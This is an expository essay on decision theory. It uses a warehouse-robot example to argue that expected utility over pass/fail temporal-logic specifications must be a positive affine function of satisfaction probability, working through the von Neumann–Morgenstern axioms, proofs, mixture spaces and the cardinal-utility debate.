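# Why expected utility over pass/fail outcomes must be affine in satisfaction probability

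## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice between risky options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They showed that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise the average of a numerical score called utility. Their theory allows any number of outcomes, but the smallest case of interest has only two, meeting a requirement or failing it. The usual claim about this case is that utility must be a positive affine function of the probability of meeting the requirement, meaning a constant plus a positive multiple of that probability.

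A warehouse robot must reach its loading bay without first entering an aisle where people are working. Its engineers have three policies, which are rules that pick the robot's next move from everything that has happened so far. Because of wheel slip and other disturbances, no policy succeeds every time. Policy A succeeds with probability 0.90, B with 0.95 and C with 0.99. Someone who cares only about success will rank C first and A last. It is less obvious that any utilities for the three policies must be spaced in proportion to the probabilities, so that the step from A to B (0.05) counts for a quarter more than the step from B to C (0.04). An engineer might well think the second step matters more, since it removes four in five of the remaining failures while the first removes only half.

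### From runs to a probability

A trajectory is one complete, possibly infinite, course of events that the robot may produce. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software tool that computes policies for noisy systems, gives a current version of the formal setup. The state at each step depends on the previous state, the input that the policy selects and a random disturbance. Once the policy and the starting state are fixed, these dynamics determine a probability distribution over infinite trajectories.

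A specification is a requirement that each trajectory either satisfies or violates. Engineers commonly write it in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The robot's specification would read "not in the aisle until at the bay". A run that ends at the bay satisfies the specification, and one that enters the aisle first violates it, in each case at a definite moment. Any run that doesn't satisfy the specification counts as violating it, including one in which the robot circles the warehouse forever, even though this can't be seen at any single moment.

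The satisfaction probability, p, is the probability that a policy, run on a given system from a given starting state, produces a trajectory that satisfies the specification. A single run has no satisfaction probability, since it either succeeds or fails.

Verification and planning, the branches of computer science that check and construct such policies, use p in two ways. Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, describe both. A planner may maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, or may impose satisfaction as a constraint. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) is an example of the constraint. Its task is to find the lowest-cost policy among those whose p reaches a given threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, policy A is excluded,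 and the planner chooses between B and C on cost alone. Because this planner ranks policies by cost as well as by whether they meet the requirement, the claim about affine utility does not cover it.

The maximising use does treat p as a utility, sometimes explicitly. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) studies systems with several players, such as two users who share a wireless channel. When a player's goal is a temporal formula, the paper gives that player a utility of 1 on every path that satisfies the formula and 0 on every other path. The expected value of this utility is exactly p. The paper's algorithm then looks for equilibria (combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) with the largest sum of the players' values. Adding one player's probability to another's needs a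 separate justification.

Some proposals for AI safety depend on the same quantities. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that aim to give quantitative guarantees about a system's behaviour by combining a formal safety specification, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the thesis behind a British research programme, Dalrymple calls for "quantitative bargaining solutions" among the people a system affects. Such bargaining generally uses the size of the numbers as well as their order, so the scale matters in practice.

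In that document, Dalrymple also uses "specification" more broadly, to mean a condition on the whole distribution of trajectories, such as an upper bound on the probability that a controller injures someone. A policy as a whole passes or fails such a condition. If the condition were "at most two failures in a hundred runs", C would pass and both A and B would fail, so it would not distinguish A from B. The claim about affine utility concerns the narrower kind, a requirement on one trajectory.

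### Lotteries, mixtures and preferences

Nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory depends on robots. Its objects are lotteries, and a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes: a list of non-negative numbers, one per outcome, that add up to one. With the two outcomes "satisfied" and "violated" the list is (p, 1 − p), and the single number p fixes it. The set of all lotteries is therefore the interval from 0 to 1. The point 0 is certain violation, the point 1 is certain satisfaction, and the three policies sit at 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. (Three outcomes would give a triangle, four a tetrahedron.)

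This step assumes that the way a policy fails doesn't matter. Two policies with the same p become the same point, even if one fails by stopping short of the bay and the other by driving into the aisle. *Decision Making under Risk*, a set of graduate microeconomics lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, explains more generally that describing options as probability distributions assumes that the decision maker cares only about the consequences and can work out their probabilities when one gamble leads into another.

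The second half of that supposition concerns mixtures. A mixture of lotteries L and M, written αL + (1 − α)M, is the lottery that results from playing L with probability α and M otherwise. If the engineers toss a fair coin to choose between policies A and C, the satisfaction probability is ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.99 = 0.945, just short of policy B's 0.95. If they choose C with probability 5/9 and A with probability 4/9, the satisfaction probability is 0.95, and the theory treats the randomised choice and policy B as the same lottery. This premise is called the reduction of compound lotteries. It is easy to overlook because it is part of the definition of a mixture and not one of the axioms.

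A preference relation ranks lotteries without assigning them numbers. The notation L ≽ M means L is at least as good as M. L ≻ M means L is strictly better (L ≽ M holds and M ≽ L does not), and L ∼ M means they are equally good.

### The four axioms and the theorem

The theorem rests on four conditions on the ranking, here for arbitrary lotteries L, M and N.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
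| Completeness | Any two lotteries are comparable | L ≽ M or M ≽ L |
| Transitivity | The ranking never runs in a circle | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Continuity | If M lies strictly between L and N, some mixture of L and N is better than M and some other mixture is worse | If L ≻ M ≻ N, there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 with αL + (1 − α)N ≻ M ≻ βL + (1 − β)N |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged | For 0 < α ≤ 1: L ≽ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N ≽ αM + (1 − α)N |

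According to HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, this form of the axioms derives from a 1967 paper by N. E. Jensen, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book had no explicit independence axiom.

Completeness often fails when there are many goals. Kulkarni and Fu give the example of a cleaning robot whose instructions rank two regions above a third but not against each other. A single requirement avoids this problem because there is only one pair of outcomes to compare.

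Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that any risk of them, however small, would be unacceptable. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant in which some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. The two versions are equivalent given the other axioms. For the robot, the mixture of C and A that is exactly as good as B is the one computed above, with weight 5/9 on C.

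Suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot runs a policy the engineers choose (heads) or policy B (tails). If the engineers prefer C to A outright, independence requires them to prefer C to A as the policy for heads too. This means preferring a satisfaction probability of 0.97 to one of 0.925, which is hard to dispute. The well-known objections to independence, most notably the Allais paradox, involve at least three outcomes, whereas here there are only two, pass and fail.

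The theorem itself, for a finite set of outcomes, has two parts. A preference relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number u(x) to each outcome x, such that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x),

where L(x) is the probability of x under L and the sums run over all outcomes. The uniqueness clause adds that a second function v does the same job as u if and only if v = a + bu for some constant a and some b greater than zero. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, proved the existence of u and its uniqueness up to such a change of scale in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

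Two functions are in play here, and much of the confusion about the claim comes from running them together. The outcome utility u assigns numbers to outcomes, so in the pass/fail case it consists of just two numbers, u(satisfied) and u(violated). The lottery value U assigns a number to every lottery, which means to every point of the interval. What ties them together is the expected-utility form, the requirement that U be the probability-weighted average of the outcome utilities:

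U(p) = p · u(satisfied) + (1 − p) · u(violated).

Kwiatkowska and colleagues assign utility 1 to satisfaction and 0 to violation, which gives policies A, B and C expected utilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Setting u(satisfied) = 100 and u(violated) = −900 instead gives 0, 50 and 90. This moves the zero point and changes the ratio of C's value to B's from about 1.04 to 1.8, but the ratio of the A-to-B increase to the B-to-C increase is still 5 to 4.

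Transforming u has a different effect from transforming U. With only two outcomes, replacing u by its square root leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, because u has only two values and any two numbers in the right order give the same ranking. In general, though, the replacement yields very different preferences over lotteries, according to the MIT notes. Taking the square root of U gives √p, which still ranks C above B and B above A but is no longer an average of two outcome utilities.

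### A claim about ranking and a claim about scale

Only a representation of a preference over pass/fail lotteries can be an affine function of p. A representation is a function that gives higher numbers to preferred lotteries and equal numbers to equally good ones. The preference itself is a ranking, so it has no numbers to multiply by b or add to a, although people sometimes shorten the theorem to say that the preference "is an affine function of p". The textbook *Game Theory* (2013) correctly says that the axioms determine the representation up to a positive affine transformation.

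A subtler mistake is to leave the expected-utility form out of the uniqueness clause. HET Website defines representation purely by order, as above, and then concludes that any other function V representing the same preferences must equal bU + c. Under that definition the conclusion is false, and √p is a counterexample. The proof relies on both functions being affine, so adding that condition to the statement is enough to correct it. Bowling and colleagues include the condition by applying their uniqueness clause to a function that both orders the lotteries correctly and averages over outcomes. Li's theorem is sound for the same reason, but the informal remark after it, that utility is an "ordinal" concept, understates the result, because an ordinal scale allows any increasing transformation and this one does not.

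The original claim therefore contains two separate claims.

(a) The ranking claim: L ≽ M if and only if the satisfaction probability of L is at least that of M.

(b) The scale claim: any representation in expected-utility form equals a + bp, with b greater than zero.

Claims (a) and (b) need different premises. Claim (a) needs only that p is all that matters about an option and that more of it is strictly better, a condition known as monotonicity. Monotonicity follows from independence once satisfaction is strictly better than violation, but one can also assume it directly, and neither approach requires utilities. Claim (b) requires the value to have the expected-utility form. The constant a is then the utility of violation, and b is the utility of satisfaction minus the utility of violation, which is positive because satisfaction is the better outcome. An engineer who ranks the three policies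 by p but reports √p as their value accepts (a) and violates none of the four axioms.

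## The two-outcome proof, step by step

The scale claim takes one line of algebra. Start from the expected-utility form and collect the terms that contain p:

U(p) = p · u(satisfied) + (1 − p) · u(violated) = u(violated) + [u(satisfied) − u(violated)] · p.

Expected utility is therefore a + bp, where a = u(violated) and b = u(satisfied) − u(violated). Its graph is a straight line from u(violated) at p = 0 to u(satisfied) at p = 1. Conversely, any straight line a + bp is the expected utility when violation has utility a and satisfaction has utility a + b. So with two outcomes, a function of p has expected-utility form exactly when it is a straight line.

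The algebra doesn't determine the sign of b. If b is positive, U rises with p. If b is zero, every lottery has the same value, and the engineers wouldn't care whether their robot always succeeded or always failed. If b is negative, they would want it to fail. The premise that certain satisfaction is strictly better than certain violation makes b positive. Since U represents the preference, U(1) must exceed U(0), and b = U(1) − U(0).

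Now take two such functions with positive slopes, U = a + bp and W = c + dp. Solving the first for p gives p = (U − a)/b. Putting this into W gives

W = (d/b) · U + (c − ad/b).

The multiplier d/b is positive, so W is a positive affine transform of U. The multiplier equals [W(1) − W(0)] / [U(1) − U(0)], and the added constant equals [U(1)W(0) − U(0)W(1)] / [U(1) − U(0)]. In *Expected Utility*, an MIT class note, Denti (2015) derives the same constants for lotteries over any number of outcomes. Suppose U is the earlier scale from −900 to 100, and W assigns 20 to violation and 70 to satisfaction. Then W = 0.05U + 65. Policy B is worth 50 under U and 67.5 under W, which matches the direct calculation 20 + 50 × 0.95.

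General proofs treat the case b = 0 separately. Any two constant functions are positive affine transforms of each other, since adding the difference between them turns one into the other. But neither is a positive affine function of p, so the original claim is false for someone who doesn't care whether the requirement is met.

### The ranking from one use of independence

To prove the ranking claim, we assume that certain satisfaction, S, is strictly preferred to certain violation, V (written S ≻ V), without assigning a number to either. We want to show that, of any two lotteries over S and V with different satisfaction probabilities, the one with the higher probability is strictly better.

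Take policies B and A, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.90. Imagine a hundred equally likely cases, with B succeeding in cases 1 to 95 and A in cases 1 to 90. The two differ only in cases 91 to 95, where B succeeds and A fails. In the other 95 cases both succeed 90 times and fail 5 times. Call the lottery over those 95 cases N. Its satisfaction probability is 90/95, or about 0.947, and

B = 0.05 S + 0.95 N,
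A = 0.05 V + 0.95 N.

Both are mixtures with the same third lottery in the same proportion. By independence, they rank as S and V do, so B ≻ A.

The same construction works for any p above q. One mixture puts weight p − q on S, the other puts the same weight on V, and both put the remaining weight, 1 − p + q, on a common lottery N with satisfaction probability q/(1 − p + q). The first mixture then has satisfaction probability (p − q) + q = p, and the second has 0 + q = q. N is a valid lottery because p ≤ 1 keeps this fraction at or below 1. The fraction is undefined only when p = 1 and q = 0, in which case the two lotteries are S and V themselves and there is nothing to prove.

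Independence was stated for "at least as good as", but the conclusion here is strict. The strict version follows because the axiom is an "if and only if". Since S ≽ V, the axiom gives p ≽ q. If q ≽ p also held, the converse would give V ≽ S, contradicting the assumption that S ≻ V.

The hundred cases are only a way to keep track of the probabilities. On the warehouse floor, A and B may fail on different runs, and A may succeed on some runs where B fails. We can still rearrange the cases because, under the reduction of compound lotteries, only the overall probability matters.

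Textbook proofs of monotonicity usually take more steps. In an earlier class note, also titled *Expected Utility*, Denti first shows that any mixture of S and V with some weight on S is better than V. Policy C puts weight 0.99 on S, so C ≻ V. Policy A is the mixture that runs C with probability 10/11 and gives V otherwise, since 10/11 × 0.99 = 0.90. Replacing V with C in that mixture gives C, so a second use of independence yields C ≻ A. The proof on HET Website follows the same plan. The one-step version makes it easier to see which axioms the argument does not use.

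### What completeness, transitivity and continuity add

The argument used S ≻ V and independence, and nothing else from the list of axioms. With two outcomes the other three axioms follow.

Completeness holds because two different lotteries have different satisfaction probabilities, and the one with the higher probability is strictly better. To compare a lottery with itself, we also need the convention that every lottery is at least as good as itself. Independence doesn't imply this convention, because if "at least as good" meant "has a strictly higher probability", independence would still hold but no lottery would be at least as good as itself. Transitivity holds because lotteries are ranked by their satisfaction probabilities, and the ordering of numbers is transitive.

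To check continuity, let L ≻ M ≻ N have satisfaction probabilities l, m and n. A mixture of L and N matches M when the weight on L is (m − n)/(l − n). A slightly larger weight makes the mixture better than M, and a slightly smaller one makes it worse. For C, B and A, the matching weight is the 5/9 found earlier. A weight of 0.6 on C gives a satisfaction probability of 0.954, above B's 0.95, and a weight of 0.5 gives 0.945, below it.

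The decomposition into S, V and a common lottery works regardless of how S and V compare. By independence, every other pair therefore has the same relation as S and V, so only four patterns are possible.

| S compared with V | Every p above q | Lottery value |
|---|---|---|
| S strictly better | p strictly better | One line with positive slope |
| Equally good | p and q equally good | A constant |
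| V strictly better | q strictly better | One line with negative slope |
| Not comparable | p and q not comparable | No single function; two lines with slopes of opposite sign |

The last row uses an idea from the theory of incomplete preferences. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, study rankings represented by a set of value functions rather than a single one, where L ≽ M holds exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high a number as M. With many outcomes, such a ranking can leave some pairs comparable and others not. With two outcomes, each function is a straight line, and a rising line and a falling line rank every pair of different lotteries in opposite orders, so if one pair is incomparable, every pair of different lotteries is.

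This matters because completeness is a contested axiom. McCarthy and colleagues quote von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark that it is "very dubious" whether the idealisation is appropriate or even convenient, and Robert Aumann's 1962 view that it is hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. The pass/fail case needs only one comparison, and someone who has adopted a requirement has presumably settled it.

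Without independence, S ≻ V implies very little about other lotteries. Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, give an example with two outcomes in which the decision maker strictly prefers one outcome for sure to the other for sure but cannot compare any other two lotteries. With such preferences, the robot would prefer certain success to certain failure but could not compare a 0.999 probability of success with certain failure. Independence rules this out because the decomposition makes a success probability of 0.999 strictly better than 0.

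Continuity can also rule out the example. Galaabaatar and colleagues prove that if a preference ranks at least one pair strictly, two continuity conditions and a weak form of transitivity together imply that it is complete and fully transitive. The first condition requires that if a sequence of mixtures, each at least as good as L, approaches some mixture, that mixture is also at least as good as L, and likewise for "at least as bad". The second requires, roughly, that a strict preference still holds after a small enough chance of something else is mixed in. The example violates the second condition, because mixing even the smallest chance of failure into certain success makes the result incomparable with certain failure.

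Continuity obtained this way doesn't imply the ranking claim. Suppose a game designer wants players to win about three games in four and values a winning probability of p at p(1.5 − p). This value is 0 for certain defeat, 0.5 for certain victory and 0.5625 at p = 0.75. The designer's preference is complete, transitive and continuous, and the designer ranks certain victory above certain defeat, but ranks a 0.75 chance of victory above certain victory.

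Independence rules out the designer's preferences. Assuming that no two different lotteries are equally good also rules them out, because the designer values p = 0.5 and p = 1 equally. Galaabaatar and colleagues show that a continuous preference without such ties, on any set of options that can be mixed, amounts to the ordinary "greater than or equal to" or "less than or equal to" relation on an interval. For pass/fail lotteries, the relation must be "greater than or equal to" because S ≻ V. This proves the ranking claim without independence, but the assumption that replaces it is not obviously weaker.

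### Independence and monotonicity are equivalent here

Monotonicity follows from independence and S ≻ V, as the decomposition shows. The converse takes one subtraction. Mix two lotteries, with satisfaction probabilities p and q, with a third whose probability is n, keeping weight α on the original lottery each time. The difference between the mixtures is

[αp + (1 − α)n] − [αq + (1 − α)n] = α(p − q).

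Since α is positive, the mixtures have the same order as p and q, so anyone who ranks by satisfaction probability satisfies independence. In the earlier coin-flip example, mixing C and A equally with B halved the gap from 0.09 to 0.045 and kept its sign. Monotonicity is equivalent to independence and S ≻ V together. S ≻ V is needed because monotonicity includes it as the case p = 1, q = 0.

So someone who prefers satisfaction to violation but rejects independence must, for at least one pair, fail to prefer the higher chance of success. (Independence requires more than preferring higher chances only when there is a third outcome.) Such a failure need not be perverse. Suppose the engineers round every probability to the nearest percent before comparing policies, so that 0.950 and 0.951 count as equally good. Their ranking is complete and transitive, and it places S above V. The two lotteries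 differ only in a weight of 0.001, which the 0.951 lottery puts on S and the 0.950 lottery puts on V. Under independence, a tie between the lotteries would imply a tie between S and V, so the engineers' ranking violates independence.

Denti proves a general result that covers this case. One preference "follows" another if it preserves every "at least as good" judgement of the other, though it may turn some strict preferences into ties. If both satisfy the axioms, the follower is either identical to the original or indifferent between all options. The rounded ranking follows the exact one, but it is neither identical to it nor indifferent between all options, so it must violate an axiom.

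A fixed tolerance works worse than rounding. Denti points out in the earlier note that if a person has transitive preferences and treats any two sums of money within some small distance of each other as equally good, that person must be indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars. Similarly, a person who treats any two policies as equally good when their satisfaction probabilities are within 0.001 of each other must be indifferent between certain failure and certain success, because a thousand such steps connect them and preferences are transitive.

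### The general uniqueness proof

With more than two outcomes, the theorem's uniqueness clause needs a longer proof. It works by calibrating each lottery, which means finding the mixture of a better and a worse lottery that is exactly as good. In Li's holiday example, someone prefers Paris to Rome and Rome to a remote village, and is indifferent between Rome for certain and a lottery that gives Paris with probability 0.7 and the village otherwise. If Paris has utility 1 and the village has utility 0, Rome has utility 0.7. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists, and monotonicity guarantees that it is unique.

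Denti's uniqueness proof uses the same device. Let U and W be two value functions that represent the same preference and respect mixtures, so that the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts. Choose two lotteries with x ≻ y, and let z be any lottery between them. The number

λ = [U(z) − U(y)] / [U(x) − U(y)]

lies between 0 and 1. Because U respects mixtures, U gives λx + (1 − λ)y the same value as z, and because U represents the preference, the two are equally good. W represents the same preference, so W must give them equal values as well:

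W(z) = λW(x) + (1 − λ)W(y).

Substituting the formula for λ turns this into W(z) = αU(z) + β, where α and β depend only on the values of x and y. If z is better than x, calibrating x against z and y gives the same constants. The same method works if z is worse than y.

With two outcomes, we take x = S and y = V. Every lottery lies between them, so the extra cases don't arise. No calibration is needed either, because a lottery with satisfaction probability p is already the mixture pS + (1 − p)V, and λ = p. The equation for W becomes W(p) = pW(1) + (1 − p)W(0), which is the expected-utility form, and the proof reduces to the algebra at the start of this section.

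Rome's calibrating number of 0.7 reflects one traveller's tastes, and another traveller with the same order of preference might put it at 0.4. Policy B's 0.95 is a fact about the policy, so two people who both prefer satisfaction to violation and both satisfy independence must agree on it, and on the calibrating number for any other policy.

### Mixture spaces and machine-checked proofs

The proofs above use very little about probability beyond the rules for mixing. Israel Herstein and John Milnor built a general theorem on this observation in 1953. Their objects need not be lotteries. A mixture set is any non-empty set with an operation that takes two elements x and y and a weight λ between 0 and 1 and returns an element, written xλy. As Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, sets them out, there are three rules:

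- x1y = x (full weight on x returns x);
- xλy = y(1 − λ)x (the order of writing doesn't matter);
- (xλy)μy = x(λμ)y (mixing again with y multiplies the weights).

By the mixture-space theorem, a preference on a mixture set is complete, transitive, continuous and independent, in Herstein and Milnor's versions of these conditions, if and only if some function U represents it and satisfies U(xλy) = λU(x) + (1 − λ)U(y). On the interval from 0 to 1, setting x = 1, y = 0 and λ = p gives the expected-utility form, U(p) = pU(1) + (1 − p)U(0).

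The three rules are weaker than they look. They hold even in a mixture set Mongin describes that has only three elements, where y prevails over x, z over y and x over z in any proper mixture, as in rock-paper-scissors. The rules also require only part of the reduction of compound lotteries. Under them, a lottery that pays $1 with probability ¼ and otherwise leads to a ⅓ chance of $1 and a ⅔ chance of $2 reduces to an even chance of each prize. If the first prize is $3 instead, the lottery has three different prizes and the rules no longer reduce it. Mongin doubts that theorists gain much from so weak a premise. This weakness doesn't matter in the pass/fail case, because every compound lottery is built from the same two outcomes and the rules reduce all of them.

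Herstein and Milnor's independence axiom is also weaker than the one used here. It covers only lotteries that are equally good, and only half-and-half mixtures. Under that version, completeness, transitivity and continuity are no longer redundant, even with two outcomes. Suppose the engineers rank every lottery by satisfaction probability, except that 0.90 and 0.95 are swapped. No two different lotteries are equally good in this ranking, so the weak axiom holds trivially. The ranking is complete and transitive and places S above V, yet it puts policy A above policy B. Only continuity rules it out. The redundancy of the three axioms depends on stating independence for all weights and as an "if and only if".

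Galaabaatar and colleagues use their result about intervals to give another proof of the mixture-space theorem. They treat each group of equally good options as a single option, which removes all ties and leaves an interval ordered by size. The pass/fail case is the smallest example of the theory, but any preference that meets the axioms and isn't indifferent between everything reduces to the same kind of interval once ties are merged.

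Computers have checked much of this reasoning. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, prove in Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking system, that for finitely many outcomes the axioms hold if and only if an expected-utility function exists. They also prove monotonicity: when one lottery is strictly better than another, one mixture of the two is strictly better than another mixture exactly when it puts more weight on the better lottery. They prove this before introducing continuity, which confirms that monotonicity doesn't depend on continuity, though their proof does assume completeness and transitivity. They also prove that multiplying the outcome utilities by a positive number preserves the representation. Li gives the machine-checked proof of the converse, that the only other change of scale allowed is adding a constant.

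## Why the ranking alone does not fix the scale

The uniqueness proofs apply only to functions that average over mixtures. Without that restriction, any strictly increasing function f of p represents the same preference, because f(p) exceeds f(q) exactly when p exceeds q. Conversely, if every higher p is strictly better, every representation must assign it a higher number and so must be a strictly increasing function of p. The function may curve or even jump. For example, it could equal p below 0.95 and p + 1 at or above 0.95.

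Three curved examples have practical uses. The square, p², is the probability that two independent runs of the same policy both succeed. The function −ln(1 − p) measures how rare failure is. Dividing it by ln 10 gives the "number of nines" that reliability engineers quote, one for 0.90 and two for 0.99. Statisticians commonly model yes-or-no events on the log-odds scale, ln[p/(1 − p)].

| Score | A (0.90) | B (0.95) | C (0.99) | Fair coin toss between A and C (0.945) | Average of the scores of A and C |
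|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.9000 | 0.9500 | 0.9900 | 0.9450 | 0.9450 |
| p² | 0.8100 | 0.9025 | 0.9801 | 0.8930 | 0.8951 |
| −ln(1 − p) | 2.303 | 2.996 | 4.605 | 2.900 | 3.454 |
| ln[p/(1 − p)] | 2.197 | 2.944 | 4.595 | 2.844 | 3.396 |

All four scores put C above B and B above A, but they space the policies differently. Between A and B, −ln(1 − p) rises by 0.69, and between B and C by 1.61. These increases are ln 2 and ln 5, because B halves A's failures and C divides B's failures by five. This is the scale of the engineer who thought the second improvement mattered more. (The two logarithmic scores are infinite at p = 1, and the log-odds is minus infinity at p = 0, so they cover the whole interval only if we allow infinite scores.)

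### The mixture test

The expected-utility form requires the value of a mixture to equal the weighted average of the values of its parts. The last two columns of the table show both quantities for a fair coin toss between A and C. They are equal for p, but not for p², where the mixture scores 0.8930 and the average is 0.8951, or for log-odds, where the figures are 2.844 and 3.396.

The gap for p² is the difference between tossing the coin once for two runs and tossing it before each run. If the engineers toss before each run, each run succeeds with probability 0.945 and both succeed with probability 0.945², or 0.8930. If they toss once and keep the chosen policy for both runs, both succeed with probability ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.9801, or 0.8951. Averaging the squares is therefore right for someone who needs two successes from a single choice of policy, but that is a different specification with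 its own satisfaction probability.

The coin toss's average log-odds of 3.396 is higher than B's 2.944, so an engineer who valued the toss at that average would choose it over B, even though it succeeds less often. To use log-odds safely, the engineer has to work out p for the coin toss as a whole first, then convert it to log-odds.

Passing the test once proves little. Log-odds passes for an even mixture of 0.10 and 0.90, whose scores of −2.197 and 2.197 average to 0, the log-odds of 0.5. Only straight lines pass for all mixtures. The lottery with satisfaction probability p is itself a mixture of certain satisfaction and certain violation, so a function that passes must satisfy

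f(p) = p · f(1) + (1 − p) · f(0),

which is the straight line from the two-outcome proof.

### Testing with fair coins only

Suppose the test covers only even mixtures, so that f has to satisfy

f((p + q)/2) = [f(p) + f(q)]/2.

If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into ten equal steps, each dividing point lies midway between its neighbours. So f must change by the same amount at every step, and f(0.9) must lie nine tenths of the way from f(0) to f(1). The same argument with other numbers of steps shows that the values of f at all fractions between 0 and 1 lie on one straight line.

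The equation does not determine the values at irrational probabilities, such as 1/√2 (about 0.7071). It has irregular solutions that match the line at every fraction but depart from it at some irrational probabilities. These solutions take arbitrarily large positive and negative values in every interval. No one can write down a formula for one, because the proof that they exist relies on the axiom of choice.

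Monotonicity rules out functions that lie on a line at every rational probability but not at every irrational one. If f is increasing, f(1/√2) must lie between f(0.70) and f(0.71), between f(0.707) and f(0.708), and so on, and only the point on the line satisfies all these bounds. Every representation of the ranking is increasing, so requiring the value of a fair coin flip between two options to be the average of their values is enough to single out the affine ones.

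A weaker condition is also enough, namely that f is bounded from above or from below on some interval. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, use a result by Radó and Baker about functions that satisfy f(z₁ + … + zₙ) = f₁(z₁) + … + fₙ(zₙ) on an open, connected region. If one of these functions is bounded in this way, all of them are straight lines with the same slope. The fair-coin equation is the special case g(p + q) = f(p) + f(q), with g(s) = 2f(s/2).

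### What the scale records

Uniqueness up to a positive affine transform therefore holds among representations in expected-utility form, and fails among representations in general. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, introduce a pair of terms for this. A utility function is "absolutely cardinal" if it is unique up to a positive affine transform without further conditions, and "relatively cardinal" if it is unique only within a given format, such as expected utility. They point out that the square or the exponential of expected utility represents a preference over lotteries as well as expected utility itself. (Squaring works only if no value is negative. On the earlier scale from −900 to 100, certain violation would score 810,000 and come out best.)

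Even with two outcomes, the lottery value U is cardinal only if we require it to have the expected-utility form. The outcome utility u is unique up to a positive affine transform with or without that requirement. This is because u consists of only two numbers, and any two pairs with the pass value above the fail value are positive affine transforms of each other.

That kind of uniqueness carries very little information. Expected utility is a line in p, so the two numbers chosen for violation and satisfaction determine the whole scale. Suppose failure means a late delivery for one engineer and an injured colleague for another. If both prefer success, they rank all pass/fail lotteries alike, and the same lines represent their preferences. The scale therefore reflects only which outcome each engineer prefers. Measuring how bad failure is requires an intermediate outcome to compare it with.

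### Baumol and the meaning of "cardinal"

Soon after von Neumann and Morgenstern's book appeared, economists began to dispute whether the expected-utility form was a convention or a discovery. Earlier economists had derived demand theory from the assumption that each additional unit of a good adds less utility than the one before, which makes sense only if the sizes of utility differences are meaningful. Vilfredo Pareto and his followers showed that demand theory needed only a ranking of bundles of goods. By the 1940s most economists accepted only ordinal utility, which is unique up to any increasing transformation, so a theorem that fixed utility up to an affine transformation looked like a return to the older idea that the sizes of utility differences are meaningful.

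Baumol argued in *The cardinal utility which is ordinal* (1958) that "in the neoclassicist's sense" the von Neumann–Morgenstern index is "just an ordinal measure" (quoted in a 2015 Econlib blog post). David Friedman disagrees in a comment on the post, arguing that the index makes it meaningful to say that one utility difference is twice another. He compares it to temperature, whose zero and unit are also arbitrary.

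In the pass/fail case, Friedman's ratios exist but don't depend on the person. The 5 to 4 ratio between the A-to-B and B-to-C steps comes from the probabilities alone. A ratio that described someone's attitude to the outcomes would need at least two differences between outcomes, and here there is only one. The temperature analogy fails for the same reason. After fixing 0 and 100 at the freezing and boiling points of water, we still have to measure how warm a bath is. With a pass/fail requirement, the two fixed points are the only outcomes, and p already gives the position of every lottery between them.

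So Baumol's conclusion holds here if "cardinal" means measuring strength of preference. But Baccelli and Mongin observe that participants in the debate who called the index ordinal missed that a relatively cardinal function satisfies a stricter uniqueness condition than an ordinary ordinal one. An engineer who averages over coin tosses may use any straight-line function of satisfaction probability with positive slope, but not log-odds.

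Many participants went further and inferred strength of preference from choices between lotteries. If someone prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y, expected utility implies that u(w) − u(x) is greater than u(y) − u(z). They concluded that this person prefers w to x more strongly than y to z.

For the three policies, an even chance of B or B is just B, with satisfaction probability 0.95, and an even chance of A or C has satisfaction probability 0.945. Everyone who prefers success therefore chooses B. The argument implies that they all prefer B to A more strongly than C to B, including the engineer who thinks the second improvement matters more. But that engineer chose B because 0.95 is greater than 0.945, and would have done so with any view about the two improvements, so the choice can't be evidence of strength of preference in this case.

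Evidence other than the ranking might help fix the scale. In 1955, the philosopher Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed comparing how much a person would pay, or how hard they would work, to exchange one thing for another. If the engineers would pay more to replace B with C than to replace A with B, a scale built on those payments could look like −ln(1 − p). Suppes and Duncan Luce later acknowledged that payment introduces a quantity from outside the original options. In the robot's case, using payments would mean that the engineers no longer care only about success.

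### Harsanyi's sum and the objection to it

The form of the scale matters more when someone adds up the utilities of different people, as the economist John Harsanyi did in a theorem published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's ranking of lotteries and one overall ranking all satisfy the expected-utility axioms. It also assumes that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better overall. Under these assumptions, a sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, on suitable scales, represents the overall ranking. Harsanyi took this to justify utilitarianism, which says that overall good is the sum of individual well-being.

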